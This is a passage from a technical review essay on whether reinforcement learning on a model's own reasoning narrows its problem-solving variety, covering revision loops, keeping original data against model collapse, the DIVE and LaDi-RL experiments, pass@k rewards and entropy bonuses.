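The largest gain, made by the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, came mostly from going over the solution again, since the model still improved from 29.4% to 55.6% without the criticism step. Some of the gain may have come from stating a readable answer on a later pass, which could look like better reasoning in earlier experiments.

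Kumar and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, is fairer because each revision counted toward the total number of solutions. Replacing half of the fresh attempts with revisions made the vote more accurate. But they had trained their model specifically to revise, so the result may not apply to models that are only prompted to do so.

Keeping attempts separate preserves alternatives that the model already produces, but it can't bring back a method that training has made very rare. A majority vote at the end may also discard the only correct attempt, which an outside checker would keep.

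### Keeping the original data

One response to concerns about model collapse in loops that change the weights is to keep the old data. Shumailov and colleagues studied a process that mostly replaced each generation's data with the latest model's output. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues examined keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it. Yi and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that the error then stays bounded, but the model doesn't keep improving.

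A simple case shows why. Suppose each model estimates the average of some numbers and then generates a new batch of the same size around its estimate. Let v be the variance of the first estimate. If every batch replaces the last, each round adds the same amount of noise, and the variance after n batches is nv. If the batches accumulate, the nth one makes up only 1/n of the data, so its noise counts for less, and the variance is

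v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This never exceeds 1.65v. After 100 batches, the variance is 100v with replacement and 1.63v with accumulation.

The result covers only methods lost by chance in sampling, not narrowing caused by the reward, which can occur even with exact averages, as under the third premise. The original data also can't restore a method they never contained. In a loop that trains on its own reasoning, the oldest data may be the model's first attempts, so keeping them preserves early mistakes as well as early variety, unless a checker has removed the mistakes.

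### Selecting for variety

In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) tested whether keeping earlier data preserves variety in a refinement loop. They trained Mistral 7B for up to six rounds on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same problem. One version drew these pairs from all rounds so far, not just the latest. Another removed outliers and then chose answers that differed as much as possible from those already chosen, and a third did both.

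The table shows results from each version's best round, with 50 attempts per training problem. The variety score measures how many different word sequences appear in a model's correct answers.

| Training data | GSM8K variety | GSM8K pass@1 | GSM8K pass@50 | MATH variety | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round | 0.309 | 71.8 | 97.5 | 0.612 | 18.6 | 60.6 |
| All rounds | 0.348 | 71.6 | 97.4 | 0.635 | 19.0 | 60.6 |
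| Latest round, varied answers | 0.440 | 71.6 | 97.6 | 0.694 | 18.8 | 59.4 |
| All rounds, varied answers | 0.448 | 72.2 | 97.2 | 0.692 | 19.4 | 58.6 |

In the ordinary loop, variety declined from round to round. With both changes, variety held steady or rose, and pass@1 did not fall. Keeping data from all rounds had only a small effect by itself, and slightly lowered variety on MATH with ten attempts per problem.

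However, more varied wording didn't help the model solve more problems. On MATH, the version with both changes had more variety than the ordinary loop, but its solve rate within 50 attempts was two points lower. With ten attempts per training problem, its solve rate was three points higher, but so was that of the version that only kept old data. *DIVE* therefore shows that a loop can keep its wording varied over several rounds, but gives little evidence that it keeps useful strategies.

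### Changing the reward

Instead of choosing different data, developers can reward a model for pass@k. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the derivative of the pass@k formula shows that this multiplies the usual push toward correct answers by

k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

For k = 8, the factor is 5.6 on a problem the model solves in 5% of attempts and 0.013 on one it solves in 60%. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems and nearly stops on easier ones, which addresses the overtraining described under the third premise. However, pass@1 improves more slowly, because a model that solves a problem 60% of the time would stay near that rate for a long time, while ordinary training would raise it toward 100%.

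The factor doesn't change which way training pushes the model on any one problem. In the earlier example, algebra would still gain on geometry, but more slowly. By the time the model reached a given accuracy, it would have lost as much of its geometry as under ordinary training.

An entropy bonus can do more in principle. It adds c times the policy's entropy to the reward. The best policy then gives each path a probability proportional to exp(r/c), where r is the path's reward. The starting policy doesn't appear in this formula, so even a method that training had nearly eliminated would return. With c = 0.5, and all wrong answers treated as one path, the best policy would use algebra in 47% of attempts and geometry in another 47%, and would be wrong in 6%.

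But there are far more ways to be wrong than right, and the bonus makes the wrong ones more likely too. With 1,000 separate wrong paths, the same bonus would leave the model right less than 2% of the time. Reducing c to 0.1 would raise its accuracy to 98%, with algebra and geometry still equally common. The bonus therefore has to be weak enough to protect pass@1 but strong enough to counter the narrowing.

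Another option is to learn mainly from wrong answers. With exact averages, a penalty of 1 for wrong answers has the same effect as a reward of 1 for right ones, because the two differ only by a constant. With small samples, the effects differ. Rewarding an algebraic solution takes probability from every other path, including a geometric one that the sample missed, whereas penalising a wrong answer gives that geometric path more probability. Penalties therefore protect rare methods when a sample misses them by chance, but they don't remove the systematic advantage of common methods. In the experiments on overtraining, pass@256 on Minerva still fell under a method that gave extra weight to wrong attempts.

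Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *LaDi-RL* that most of these methods still explore one token at a time. A model can easily replace "therefore" with "so", but switching from algebra to geometry changes the whole solution. In their method, the model first produces a block of numbers that represents its line of reasoning, then writes the answer from it. During training, a repulsive force pushes the blocks for the same question apart. The model writes several answers from each block, and the block's reward is the average of their rewards, so a good line of reasoning isn't judged by one bad answer alone.

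On code, pass@1 was 9.4 points higher than with token-level reinforcement learning, and on mathematics it was 5.7 points higher. Pass@k was also higher than the starting model's. Protecting variety therefore doesn't have to lower pass@1. But before the reinforcement learning, the model had trained on a large set of supplied solutions, including reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics. Some of the gain in pass@k may have come from those solutions, which are outside information.
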